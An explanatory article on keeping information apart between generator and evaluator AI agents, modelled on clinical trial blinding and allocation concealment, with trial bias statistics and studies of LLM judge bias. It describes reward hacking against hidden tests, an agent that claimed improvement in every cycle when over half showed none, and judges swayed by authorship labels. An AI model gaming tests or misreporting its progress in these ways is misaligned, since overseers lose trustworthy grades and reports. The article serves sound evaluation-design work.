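# Information barriers between generator and evaluator agents, modelled on clinical trial blinding

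## Blinding and allocation concealment, and their counterparts for AI agents

In many AI systems, one agent produces a piece of work and a second agent grades it. An agent here is a language model that can act (edit files, run programs, search the web) as well as write text. Developers use the grade to decide whether to accept the work or send it back, so the grade should depend only on the work. Two things commonly prevent this. The grading agent may learn something irrelevant, such as which company's model wrote the work, and raise or lower the grade because of it. The producing agent may learn what the grader will check and build something that passes the check without doing the job. An *information barrier* is any arrangement that keeps specified information from reaching one agent or the other.

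Clinical trialists have long faced both problems. They developed a separate remedy for each, blinding and allocation concealment, and have since measured what happens when the remedies fail. Their findings make trials a useful, though imperfect, model for designing a grading pipeline.

### Who does what in a randomised trial

A randomised trial assigns participants to treatments at random and compares the results. Participants who get the same treatment form an *arm* of the trial. In a test of a new painkiller, one arm might take the drug while the other takes a placebo, an inert pill of the same size, colour and taste. Because the assignment is random, older or sicker people should not be concentrated in either arm, so a later difference in pain between the arms can count as evidence about the drug.

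Several people deal with each participant during a trial. A recruiter checks that the person is eligible, obtains consent and enrols them. A care provider, such as a doctor or physiotherapist, looks after them. An outcome assessor decides whether the participant experienced the outcome of interest, often from measurements that a separate data collector has gathered. An analyst then compares the arms. One person may do more than one of these jobs.

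The standard vocabulary comes from CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist of what a trial report should contain, first published in 1996 and now 30 items long. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes *allocation concealment* as a mechanism that prevents foreknowledge of the next treatment assignment. The recruiter must decide whether to accept a participant, and obtain consent, without knowing which arm comes next. This prevents *selection bias*, in which the arms differ from the start because somebody steered particular people into them. *Concealment and Masking* (Yu, Cook and Heagerty) gives the example of a clinician who believes that a treatment would be bad for older patients. If the clinician can predict the next assignment, they may hold older patients back until the control arm comes up, which makes the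 treatment arm younger.

*Blinding*, also called masking, means withholding the assigned treatment from people whom the knowledge might influence. It applies once the participant has joined an arm. CONSORT 2025 associates a lack of blinding with *ascertainment bias*, a distortion in how people measure or judge outcomes. For example, an assessor who knows that a patient took the new drug may hear "a bit better" as "better". SPIRIT's *Blinding (masking)*, a guidance page for people writing trial protocols, lists other biases that knowing the arm can cause: performance bias, where staff adjust doses or add other care for one arm, and attrition bias, where they withdraw participants or drop them from the analysis unevenly.

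Only one of the two safeguards is always available. Hopewell and colleagues state that investigators can always conceal an allocation successfully but cannot always blind. The difference comes down to timing. Before enrolment, the next assignment is an entry on a list. The recruiter does not need it, and it has had no effects yet that could give it away, so a trial can keep it in a sealed envelope or on a central computer. After enrolment, the assignment is something that happens to a person. Nobody can blind a participant in a trial that compares the pain of drawing blood from the ear with that of drawing it from the thumb, to take CONSORT's own example, and a drug with a distinctive side effect may reveal itself after a week. (Investigators can still fail at concealment. For instance, a recruiter who knows the pattern behind a random list can sometimes work out the next entry, so Hróbjartsson,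 Boutron and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, ask protocol authors to put such details in a separate document that recruiters cannot open.)

Trials can often blind the outcome assessor even when full blinding isn't feasible. A surgeon knows which operation they performed, but an outside observer can judge photographs of the wound without knowing. Blinding the assessor matters most for outcomes that require judgement, such as pain, and probably matters very little for death from any cause.

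The term "double blind" is ambiguous. CONSORT cites a survey of 200 trials described as double blind, which used 18 different combinations of blinded groups. About one in five had not blinded participants, care providers or data collectors. CONSORT therefore recommends that trial reports state who was blinded. In AI, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) uses the term differently, for an arrangement in which Google cannot read an outside evaluator's test prompts and the evaluator cannot read the weights (the learned numbers) of Google's Gemini model. Hiding the prompts resembles allocation concealment, but hiding the weights protects Google's property and does not stop the evaluator from favouring or disfavouring Gemini.

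It is better to list what information each role may access. Yu and colleagues do this in a table for BackInAction, a trial of acupuncture for older adults with chronic back pain. The acupuncturists necessarily knew whom they were treating but had no access to outcome data, while the assessors handled outcome data without knowing which treatment participants had received. Information was therefore restricted in both directions, as it needs to be between a pair of AI agents.

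### The generator, the evaluator and the program between them

The agent that produces the work is the *generator*, and the agent that grades it is the *evaluator*. When the evaluator is a language model, researchers also call it an *LLM judge*. The finished work that the generator passes to the evaluator is the *artifact*.

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers download their past orders as a spreadsheet. A short specification requires one row per order, dates in the customer's time zone, and refunded orders clearly marked. A coding agent, the generator, reads the specification, writes code, runs it, hits errors, and rewrites it. Its artifact is the final set of code files. A second agent, the evaluator, reads the specification and the code, tests the download on sample customers, and returns a score out of ten with a list of faults. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, starts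 both agents and passes files between them.

The orchestrator could pass on much more than the specification and the code. It holds the generator's *production history*, meaning the instructions, reasoning, drafts and conversation that led to the artifact. It also has a record of which model wrote the code, what score the last version got, and whether a failing grade will delay a launch. Finally, it holds the sample customers, which are *hidden tests* as long as the generator cannot read them. A language model's response depends only on its training and its *context*, which is all the text it can read when it responds. Whoever writes the orchestrator therefore controls what each agent can find out more completely than any trial manager can control what a nurse overhears.

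Such pipelines are in use. An engineering post by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a system for building whole applications. A planner writes the specification, a generator builds it, and an evaluator clicks through the running result as a user would, with the agents communicating through files. Anthropic also sells a version of this loop as a service. According to the service's documentation, *Define outcomes*, the grader works in a separate context so that the generator's implementation choices do not influence it. This is assessor blinding, though the documentation does not use the term.

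| In a trial | In the pipeline | In the order-download example | Barrier keeps it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessor | Evaluator | The agent that scores the code | – |
| Recruiter and care provider | Generator | The agent that writes the code | – |
| Definition of the outcome | Specification | One row per order, local dates, refunds marked | Nobody |
| Treatment arm | Who or what made the artifact | Which model, or which person, wrote the code | Evaluator |
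| Clinical notes | Production history | The coding agent's instructions, reasoning and failed drafts | Evaluator |
| Upcoming assignment | Tests or tasks to come | The sample customers the evaluator will try | Generator |

The last row is the loosest match. In both cases, somebody acts on advance knowledge of a step that was supposed to be unpredictable. But a recruiter who knows the next assignment changes who enters the trial, while a generator that knows the next test changes what it builds. If the coding agent could see the sample customers, it could write code that returns a perfect spreadsheet for them and nonsense for everyone else. Raising the evaluator's score without doing what the score was meant to measure is called *reward hacking*.

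### Two conditions for a barrier

One condition concerns the evaluator. **For a given artifact, the score should not vary with the hidden side information**, meaning facts such as authorship, production history, stakes and earlier verdicts. LLM judges can give the same work different scores on different runs, so the condition applies to the whole spread of scores:

P(score | artifact, specification, side information) = P(score | artifact, specification)

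Checking it takes a simple experiment. Keep the code identical, change only the side information, and compare the scores.

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* and compared their judges to blind outcome assessors. Their generators answered questions after reading the opinions of six simulated peers. LLM judges then rated each answer from one to five, once seeing only the question and answer and once seeing the peers' opinions as well. The answers were identical, but the ratings changed, and in opposite directions for different judges. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, one judge tended to rate answers higher when all the peers had been right and lower when all had been wrong. Four judges showed the reverse pattern, and a sixth barely reacted. Most of these judges were small models and the peers were artificial, so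 the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The difference in direction is more troubling, because no single correction could remove the bias from all six judges. Guerra and colleagues add that clinical trials specify in advance what assessors may know, whereas published AI evaluations often don't report what the judge was shown.

This barrier allows the evaluator to see the specification, but it is easy to withhold it by accident. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied whether judges received the material that the work had to respect, such as a source document or a list of instructions. They call a judge without that material "blind", which is nearly the opposite of the usage in trials, where a blinded assessor does not know the treatment arm but still examines the patient and has the definition of the outcome. On a benchmark of claims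 checked against documents, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents, where 0.5 is guessing, and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. Using a more expensive judge did not close the gap, although the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

When a system revised its answers on the advice of such a judge, the share of requirements it met on an instruction-following test fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise, without giving it a report, brought the share to 87%. The judge had not been given the task, which is a harsh condition, but a judge that had the user's request and lacked only the detailed constraints did nearly as much harm. Question-answering scores also fell, while the loss on arithmetic was within noise. In the order-download example, an evaluator without the specification cannot tell that refunds needed marking, and may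 well advise the generator to remove the clutter.

The other condition concerns the generator. **For a given specification, the artifact should not vary with the evaluator's secrets**:

P(artifact | specification, secrets) = P(artifact | specification)

The condition allows the artifact and the tests to be related, but only through the specification. For example, good code marks refunds and a good test checks refunds because the specification mentions them. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied this separation when building the FeatureLoop benchmark, described in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*. One author writes the tests and another writes a reference solution, both from the same specification but in separate workspaces, so that the tests cannot simply copy the solution's quirks. The new tests for each stage must fail on the previous version of the reference code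 and pass on the new one. Feng and colleagues also ran the tests on later public versions of each project and discarded any task whose complete solution already appeared there.

The system's designer decides what to keep secret. In the design experiments that Anthropic describes, the generator and the evaluator both had the four grading criteria in their prompts, which in effect made the criteria part of the specification. Even before any feedback, the generator's first drafts were noticeably better than those of a model without the criteria. The experiments also show how strongly a generator responds to information about its grading. A phrase in the criteria about "museum quality" pushed the designs towards a common look that nobody had asked for.

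Meeting both conditions does not make a grade correct. A barrier can remove a source of error, but the evaluator must still be able to recognise good work. An evaluator that gives everything seven out of ten fully meets the first condition. Guerra and colleagues found a less extreme case when they gave judges answers already known to be right. The judges rated these answers four or five 97.5% of the time with the answer key, but only 73.3% of the time without it.

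### Where the analogy strains

Unlike a pill, a generator can have a stake in the result, in that its training or instructions may favour a passing grade. It also writes what the evaluator reads. Recruiters and doctors in clinical trials have hopes for a treatment too, and some have subverted the allocation, but the assessor examines a patient, not something they wrote. If a coding agent adds a comment to its code claiming that it tested every kind of refund, the evaluator sees that claim even if the orchestrator withholds the log. Such claims deserve little trust. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports a small pilot in which one agent made repeated changes whose effect was measured on simulated users. The agent declared an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured change was zero or negative. Because the agent declared an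 improvement every time, its claims gave no information about which changes had worked.

A separate evaluator did not solve the problem in that pilot. Park and Choi also tried a strong judge that read the full artifact, the latest changes and its own past verdicts. Forty-four percent of the changes it accepted made things worse for the simulated users. On a second task, where the artifact itself contained the evidence of success, the same judge made no such mistakes. The corresponding remedy in a clinical trial is to have the assessor examine the patient instead of reading the care provider's account.

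The two agents may also be the same model. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) describes a version of Anthropic's service in which each round starts a fresh grader with the same model and tools as the writer but no access to the writer's reasoning. A fresh context removes only text, so the grader still has whatever habits and gaps the writer got from training. Trials sometimes let one person treat and assess, and the usual improvement is to add a blind second assessor, but that assessor is a different person rather than a copy of the first without the relevant memories. Anthropic's engineers report that separating the roles reduces leniency but does not eliminate it, since the evaluator is still a language model inclined to be generous to language models' output. They found it far easier to tune a separate evaluator to be sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

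A generator also usually learns its score and the reasons for it, whereas the acupuncturists in BackInAction never learned how their patients had scored. Anthropic's design experiments ran for 5 to 15 rounds, and its commercial service allows 3 by default and up to 20. Each explanation reveals something about what the evaluator is meant to keep hidden, so the second condition can hold strictly only for the first draft.

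In Nowicki and Bhat's example, this took only two rounds of feedback. The writer had to produce a brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars, and it was told only to cover the economics of a named operator. The grader's private rubric required a profit or loss figure cited to the company's annual or quarterly filing with the US securities regulator. The first draft cited a news article, and the grader explained that only a regulatory filing would do. The second cited a press release filed with the regulator, and the grader explained that this was the wrong kind of filing. The third draft passed. The feedback improved the brief, as intended, but the writer had in effect read that line of the rubric, so the passing grade no longer showed what the writer would have produced from its instructions alone.

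## How far unblinded assessors bias trial results

Clinical trialists have used two methods to measure how much an assessor's knowledge of the treatment arm changes a trial's result, and the findings conflict.

A *within-trial comparison* uses trials in which two people assessed the same patients, but only one knew which treatment each patient had received. The researcher calculates the treatment effect separately from each person's assessments. Because the patients, treatments and random allocation are the same in both calculations, few things other than blinding can explain a difference between the two estimates.

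A *meta-epidemiological study* usually compares different trials, although some reviewers use the term for both methods. It starts from meta-analyses, each of which pools several trials of one treatment question, such as whether a dressing heals leg ulcers. If four of the ulcer trials blinded their assessors and three did not, the researcher compares the effect in the unblinded trials with the effect in the blinded ones, does the same for dozens of other meta-analyses, and averages the differences. Trials are compared only with others on the same question, but the unblinded trials may still differ from the blinded ones in ways other than blinding.

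Both methods usually express the result as a *ratio of odds ratios* (ROR). The odds of a bad outcome are the number of patients who had it divided by the number who did not. An odds ratio divides the odds in the treated arm by the odds in the control arm, so a value below 1 favours the treatment. Then:

ROR = odds ratio without blinding / odds ratio with blinding

If a treatment has a blinded odds ratio of 0.80 and the ROR is 0.82, its unblinded odds ratio would be 0.80 × 0.82, or about 0.66. A 20% reduction in the odds would therefore look like a 34% reduction. If half of the control patients do badly, this corresponds to 44% of treated patients doing badly with blinding and 40% without it, so the apparent benefit grows from about 6 percentage points to about 10. A treatment with no effect, and so a true odds ratio of 1, would have an unblinded odds ratio of 0.82 and look mildly useful.

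### The same patients, assessed twice

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome. Most of the trials tested surgery or another procedure, and most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's angina was. The pooled ratio of odds ratios (ROR) was 0.64, with a 95% interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 0.43 to 0.96. RORs in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. In 15 of the 21 trials, the unblinded assessors judged the treatment more favourably than the blinded assessors did.

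This bias came from very few patients. In the 12 trials with suitable data, the two assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and most of their disagreements cancelled out. Reclassifying a median of 3% of patients per trial would have removed the bias. For example, suppose each arm has 100 patients. The blinded assessor counts 20 failures in the treated arm and 25 in the control arm, an odds ratio of 0.75. The unblinded assessor agrees about everyone except six treated patients, whose wounds they judge to have healed. That leaves 14 failures in the treated arm, an odds ratio of 0.49 and an ROR of 0.65.

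Unblinded assessors were more lenient than blinded assessors with both arms, recording 18% fewer failures among the control patients and 35% fewer among the treated patients.

Unblinded assessors did not always favour the new treatment. In a trial comparing a new oral drug for cytomegalovirus retinitis, an eye infection, with the established intravenous version, the unblinded assessments strongly favoured the intravenous drug. Hróbjartsson and colleagues included this trial in their average unchanged. If they had reversed its result to measure the size of the bias regardless of direction, the pooled ROR would have been 0.57.

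*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of two follow-up reviews by the same group. The 2013 review covered outcomes measured on a scale and found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40). Multiplying by π/√3, as Page and colleagues do, and exponentiating gives an ROR of about 0.66, close to the figure for yes-or-no outcomes. The 2014 review covered the time until an event and used hazard ratios, which compare how fast events occur in each arm. In ordinary trials, the ratio of hazard ratios was 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93). In a separate group of retinitis trials comparing an oral drug with its intravenous form, it was 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82), again favouring the established treatment.

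### Comparisons between trials

Average bias is less clear in studies that compare different trials. Page and colleagues pooled four such studies, which had mixed objective and subjective outcomes, and got an ROR of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) for unblinded assessors. They contrasted this with an ROR of 0.64 for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, which is the within-trial result from Hróbjartsson and colleagues. The two figures differ in method as well as type of outcome, so subjectivity may not explain the whole gap.

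BRANDO, a 2012 study by Savović and colleagues, combined data from seven earlier studies and offers a fairer comparison because it used one method throughout. For trials without double blinding, its ROR was 0.77 (0.61 to 0.93) with subjective outcomes, 0.91 (0.64 to 1.33) with objective outcomes other than death, and 1.07 (0.78 to 1.48) with death. This pattern would be expected if outcomes that require judgement are more open to bias. However, because "double blind" is so ambiguous, BRANDO cannot isolate the effect of unblinded assessors.

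*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) examined the blinding of patients, care providers and assessors separately. The study, called MetaBLIND, drew on 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials, all from reviews published by Cochrane, an organisation that synthesises medical evidence. The researchers wrote to some trial authors when reports were unclear. For assessors of subjective outcomes, the ROR was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) across 397 trials. Bias did not grow with subjectivity either. The ROR was 0.94 for outcomes needing little judgement, such as heart rate, 1.05 for a middle group that included wound infections, and 1.10 for outcomes such as depression scores. All three intervals were wide and included 1. Hróbjartsson was also an author of this study, so the conflicting results do not come from rival research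 groups.

Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues reviewed 47 studies of both kinds in *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023). The table lists their estimates for unblinded assessors alongside the others.

| Comparison | Source | ROR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients, 21 trials, mostly subjective outcomes | Hróbjartsson and colleagues | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Same patients, 3 studies pooled | Pitre and colleagues | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
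| Different trials, 12 studies pooled | Pitre and colleagues | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Different trials, 4 studies pooled, all outcomes | Page and colleagues | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) |
| Different trials, subjective outcomes | Moustgaard and colleagues | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| Different trials, 1 study adjusted for confounding | Pitre and colleagues | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) |

These rows overlap. The within-trial figure of 0.86 combines Hróbjartsson's 2012 and 2014 reviews with a 2021 study of cancer trials, in which local investigators reported higher response rates than blinded central reviewers. The cancer study probably has most of the weight in the combined figure, because the figure's interval is much narrower than the two reviews could produce alone.

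The adjusted figure of 1.04 appears to come from MetaBLIND again, since it rests on the same 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials. MetaBLIND's ROR was already 1.01 before any adjustment, so adjusting for confounding does not explain why it differs from the other twelve studies. The difference between 0.82 (a clear bias) and 1.04 (no bias) therefore does not show that adjustment removes the bias.

### Why the two methods disagree

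A comparison between trials is confounded if the blinded and unblinded trials also differ in some other way that affects the result. Moustgaard and colleagues found that trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment and twice the odds of complete outcome data. Flaws in these areas tend to exaggerate benefits, which would make a lack of blinding look worse than it is. They might explain part of Pitre's 0.82, but they cannot explain why MetaBLIND found no effect.

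Moustgaard and colleagues suggest one factor that could mask bias from unblinded assessors. Some trials imitate everyday practice, with broad entry criteria and little control over whether patients stick to the treatment. These trials may find smaller benefits and may also be less likely to blind assessors, in which case the smaller benefits would offset any exaggeration from the lack of blinding. The researchers adjusted for concealment, missing data, trial size and patient blinding one at a time, and the result barely changed. They could not adjust for several at once, or for anything they had not measured.

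Misclassifying trials as blinded or unblinded also hides bias. Trial reports often fail to state who was blind to what, so Moustgaard and colleagues had to infer who was blinded. For example, they counted the assessors in a placebo-controlled drug trial as blinded if the report called the trial "double blind". They had planned to repeat the analysis using only trials whose status was certain, but too few qualified. Random classification errors mix blinded and unblinded trials within each group, which pulls the ROR towards 1. Blinding that fails midway through a trial has the same effect.

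The choice of trials also matters. MetaBLIND could use only meta-analyses that contained both blinded and unblinded trials, so it excluded any field where every trial is blinded because everyone thinks blinding is essential. Reviewers may also be more willing to pool blinded and unblinded trials when their results already agree.

Within-trial comparisons avoid most of these problems but have some of their own. The blinded and unblinded assessors often differ in more than their knowledge of who received which treatment. In one trial, a clinician inspected patients' facial folds in person while the blinded evaluators judged photographs. If photographs are harder to judge, random errors will pull the blinded odds ratio towards 1, and the clinician will appear to exaggerate the treatment effect even if impartial. Hróbjartsson and colleagues looked for five such differences. No trial was free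 of them, though they did not clearly affect the results. Trials with both kinds of assessor are also rare, and the 21 in the review were heavily skewed towards surgery, so their average may not hold for medicine in general.

Of the two kinds of evidence, the within-trial evidence is stronger on whether knowing the treatment can change an assessment, but weaker on how much this matters in a typical trial. The two main results, 0.64 and 1.01, are also closer than they look, because an average ROR of about 0.9 falls inside both intervals.

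Moustgaard and colleagues called their finding surprising. They left open whether blinding matters less than people believe, whether studies of this type are unreliable, or whether their own study was too imprecise. They advised trialists to keep blinding until someone replicated the result. The *BMJ* published the study alongside an editorial, *Blindsided* (2020), subtitled "challenging the dogma of masking in clinical trials".

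Pitre and colleagues answered that MetaBLIND's intervals were too wide to rule out bias in either direction. They put the burden of proof on those who would drop blinding. They pointed out that non-randomised studies often agree with randomised ones, but doctors trust them less because nobody can tell in advance which ones will be wrong. The same, they argued, may be true of unblinded trials. However, they judged nearly all of the 47 studies in their own analysis to be at high or probably high risk of bias. They rated their certainty about unblinded assessors as moderate for the within-trial result and low for the unadjusted comparison between trials.

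Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) later surveyed 41 studies in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*. They report an ROR of 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) for unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes and rate the certainty as high. That rating is hard to reconcile with MetaBLIND, which found no average bias for the same kind of outcome. The survey also isn't the replication that Moustgaard and colleagues asked for, because it draws on existing studies.

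### Participants, care providers and reported harms

Patients who report their own pain or fatigue are also assessors, and they usually have a stake in the result. A 2014 review by Hróbjartsson's group examined 12 trials that had, in effect, randomised patients to a blinded or an unblinded version of the same comparison. Lack of blinding exaggerated the benefit by 0.56 standard deviations, a very large bias. But the finding comes from complementary medicine. Page and colleagues report an exaggeration of 0.63 standard deviations for acupuncture and 0.17 for other treatments, with essentially none in drug trials.

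Wang and colleagues report an ROR of 0.36 (0.28 to 0.48) for unblinded patients who report their own outcomes. Converting the 0.56 and its interval with the formula above gives exactly these numbers, so the estimate seems to rest on the same 12 trials and is not a general figure for medicine. In comparisons between trials, the RORs for unblinded patients are closer to 1, at 0.85 (0.76 to 0.96) in Pitre's pool of four studies and 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) in MetaBLIND.

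Neither review found a clear bias from leaving care providers unblinded. MetaBLIND's ROR was 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) for outcomes that depend on a clinician's decision, such as hospital readmission, and Pitre's was 0.92 (0.79 to 1.07).

The results differ for side effects. In *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) began with 10,069 trials and compared only those that matched on the drug's formulation, daily dose and type of control. Because the outcome is a harm, an ROR below 1 means that a drug looks safer in unblinded trials than in blinded ones. The ROR was 0.68 (0.53 to 0.88) when participants were unblinded and 0.68 (0.53 to 0.87) when care providers were. The values were nearly the same for objective and subjective harms. MetaBLIND's smaller analysis of harms, which compared double-blind trials with the rest, also found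 an ROR below 1, at 0.64 (0.38 to 1.04).

Blinding the assessor made no difference to reported harms. The ROR was 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) across 858 trials, a far more precise null result than MetaBLIND's. Xu and colleagues suggest that patients and clinicians had often reported the harm, or failed to, before any assessor saw the data, so blinding the assessor could not remove bias from that earlier step. Some trials may also have blinded assessors for benefits but not for harms.

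### How often open trials blind the assessor

Few trialists have reported blinding the assessor in open trials, where patients or doctors know the treatment. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined trials that four leading medical journals published in 2010. Of the 125 open trials whose main outcome needed an assessor, 26% reported blinded assessment, 22% reported unblinded assessment, and 51% gave no information.

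Trialists also reported blinding less often for outcomes that somebody had to rate (24%) than for those read directly from an instrument (30%), even though judgement matters more in ratings. Blinding varied much more with who did the assessing. Assessors with no other role in the trial were blinded in 71% of cases, compared with 24% for doctors and carers, but only 17% of the open trials relied on independent assessors alone.

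### What carries over to an evaluator agent

The dispute over MetaBLIND is partly about method. Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors because doing so is expensive, but AI developers can make the same comparison by running an evaluator agent a second time. Comparing average scores between pipelines that happen to blind and pipelines that do not would bring back the confounding that makes MetaBLIND hard to interpret.

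High agreement between blinded and unblinded grades does not rule out substantial bias. In the trials, a net shift in 3% of patients produced a substantial bias because the shifts favoured one arm. A few changed verdicts could likewise decide which of two coding agents looks better. General leniency may do more harm in a pipeline than in a trial. Leniency towards both arms of a trial partly cancels out when they are compared, but a pipeline that accepts any artifact scoring above seven out of ten has no control arm to offset it.

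Blinding should matter most where the grade needs judgement, because an assessor's expectations can only affect a result that the assessor has some freedom to decide. The trial evidence for this is suggestive but not settled. BRANDO supports it and MetaBLIND does not. In Hróbjartsson's 21 trials, the bias was larger for the most subjective outcomes (0.55, against 0.93 for moderately subjective ones), but the trend could easily be chance. In the order-download example, a program can check whether the spreadsheet has one row per order, and knowing which model wrote the code will not change the result. Whether refunds are "clearly marked" is a matter of opinion, so blinding should protect that part of the grade first.

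The direction of the bias depends on what the assessor hopes for or expects. Most trial assessors seem to have hoped that the new treatment would work, but those in the retinitis trials favoured the old one. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore warn against using the average bias they found as a correction factor, because the size and direction of the bias in any particular trial are unpredictable. Training and instructions can bias an LLM judge in either direction, even if it doesn't hope for anything, and the judges that Guerra and colleagues tested shifted in opposite directions when given the same information. A developer who knows only that an evaluator was unblinded cannot tell whether to adjust its scores up or down.

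## Hiding from the evaluator who made the work

Authorship corresponds to the treatment arm in a clinical trial, and the evaluator can learn it in several ways. The orchestrator may state it, for instance by asking for a review of "the code Claude wrote". A filename, a folder name or the author field in a code repository may also reveal it. Style is another clue, because models differ in how they comment code or punctuate sentences. If the generator and the evaluator learned from the same data, the evaluator may favour the generator's work even without identifying its author.

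A developer can easily delete a label or rename a file. Traces of style and the effects of shared training are harder to remove.

### Labels and filenames

The effect of a label is hard to measure on ordinary text because the text's style and quality also affect the score. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by having models choose text instead of writing it. They gave ten models a pool of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as an event or a character, and asked each model to pick the 20 most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times, producing 300 selections. Every sentence came from the same pool, so no selection had its own writing style. The selections still differed recognisably between models. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the most similar others identified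 the right model 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The same ten models then judged all 300 selections without labels, scoring each from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how much the ingredients depended on one another, and whether the story was worth telling. Seven judges gave their own selections a higher average than other models' selections, and for three of them the gap was statistically significant. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly, so Kimi's high scores for them may have been accurate. Two judges rated their own selections significantly lower than other models' selections.

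Chae and colleagues used a statistical model to separate favouritism from merit, adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge. After this adjustment, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06) when they excluded two weak judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, whose ratings for every criterion fell on two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time. A judge that gives almost everything a six will appear to favour itself if its own selections deserve lower scores.

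Because the result depended on this exclusion, the researchers also reanalysed all ten judges while letting the strength of self-preference differ between them. The average was still 0.18, but its interval widened to −0.08 to 0.44. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that judges share a self-preference. It does not rule out self-preference in individual judges, since the estimates varied widely between them.

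The labels had a much clearer effect. For each judge, Chae and colleagues formed 40 pairs of selections with nearly equal blind scores, one by the judge and one by another model. The judge then rated every selection under two labels, "your own selection" and the work of "another language model". The real author made no detectable difference, but the "your own selection" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points, ranging from 0.29 for coherence to 0.57 for how much the ingredients depended on one another.

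All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised scores for selections labelled "own" and lowered them for those labelled "other". Two judges only raised scores under "own", GPT-5.5 only lowered them under "other", and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them under both.

A follow-up used 90 research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. On ten-point scales, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Neither task had right answers, so the effect may be smaller where an evaluator can check the work against something.

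A filename can also reveal authorship. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) used four documents that Popov had written without AI and never put online, including an exam answer and an extract from an unfinished book. Three current models scored the writing in each document from 0 to 10. The text stayed the same, but the filename was either plain or ended in "from" and a name: Sergey (Popov's own), Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Popov ran each combination 152 times, producing 10,944 scores.

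On average, the filenames mattered little. Compared with a plain filename or "Sergey", an AI model's name lowered scores by 0.09 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon, and raised them by 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But the score for a single document varied with the filename by up to 0.39 for GPT, 0.68 for Gemini and 0.85 for Claude. Claude's 0.85 range was 44% of the difference between its average scores for the best and worst documents.

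The judges did not consistently favour their own model family. Claude scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher with "Claude" in the filename than with a rival's name, but the book extract 0.56 points lower. Over all four documents, seeing its own name changed a judge's scores by −0.10 points for Claude, −0.04 for GPT and +0.05 for Gemini.

Differences in design could explain why the "own" label helped with every judge in one experiment but not in the other. Chae and colleagues told the judge directly that the work was its own, and left out model names to exclude the effect of reputation. A judge in Popov's experiment had to connect the word "Claude" with itself, and may instead have responded to what it had learned about Claude's reputation. Popov's documents were human-written, so an AI model's name on them may also have seemed implausible.

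Popov's second study makes this last explanation less likely. It used 90 texts by models from the three families. Even when judges scored texts from their own family, labelling the texts with that family's name instead of a rival's raised scores by only 0.02 points each for GPT and Claude, and 0.16 for Gemini. All three judges scored texts about 0.1 points lower under an AI model's name than under a person's.

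Popov suggests scrambling metadata before grading. This treats different artifacts equally, but it does not reveal a true score, because the judges often scored files without a name lower than files with one. The orchestrator should therefore strip names from every artifact or from none.

A label's effect also depends on how the file reaches the evaluator. The service that Popov used drops filenames, so the main experiment put them in the prompt. In a small check with Claude and the exam answer, putting the "Claude" filename in the prompt raised the score from 3.56 to 4.25. When another Claude model started the judge and passed it the same text, the filename made almost no difference (5.57 and 5.58). When the judge opened an actual file, the filename lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. Published label effects may therefore not carry over to a different pipeline, even one with the same judge.

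Reading the evaluator's explanations may not reveal the problem. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked two models to choose the better of two texts, attached a label to each, and then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first of two answers to a question 62% of the time when it was labelled as coming from a human expert and the other as coming from "an unknown source", but only 44% after the swap. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first of two short stories 83% of the time when it was labelled as written by a human and the other as written by a language model, and 61% after the swap.

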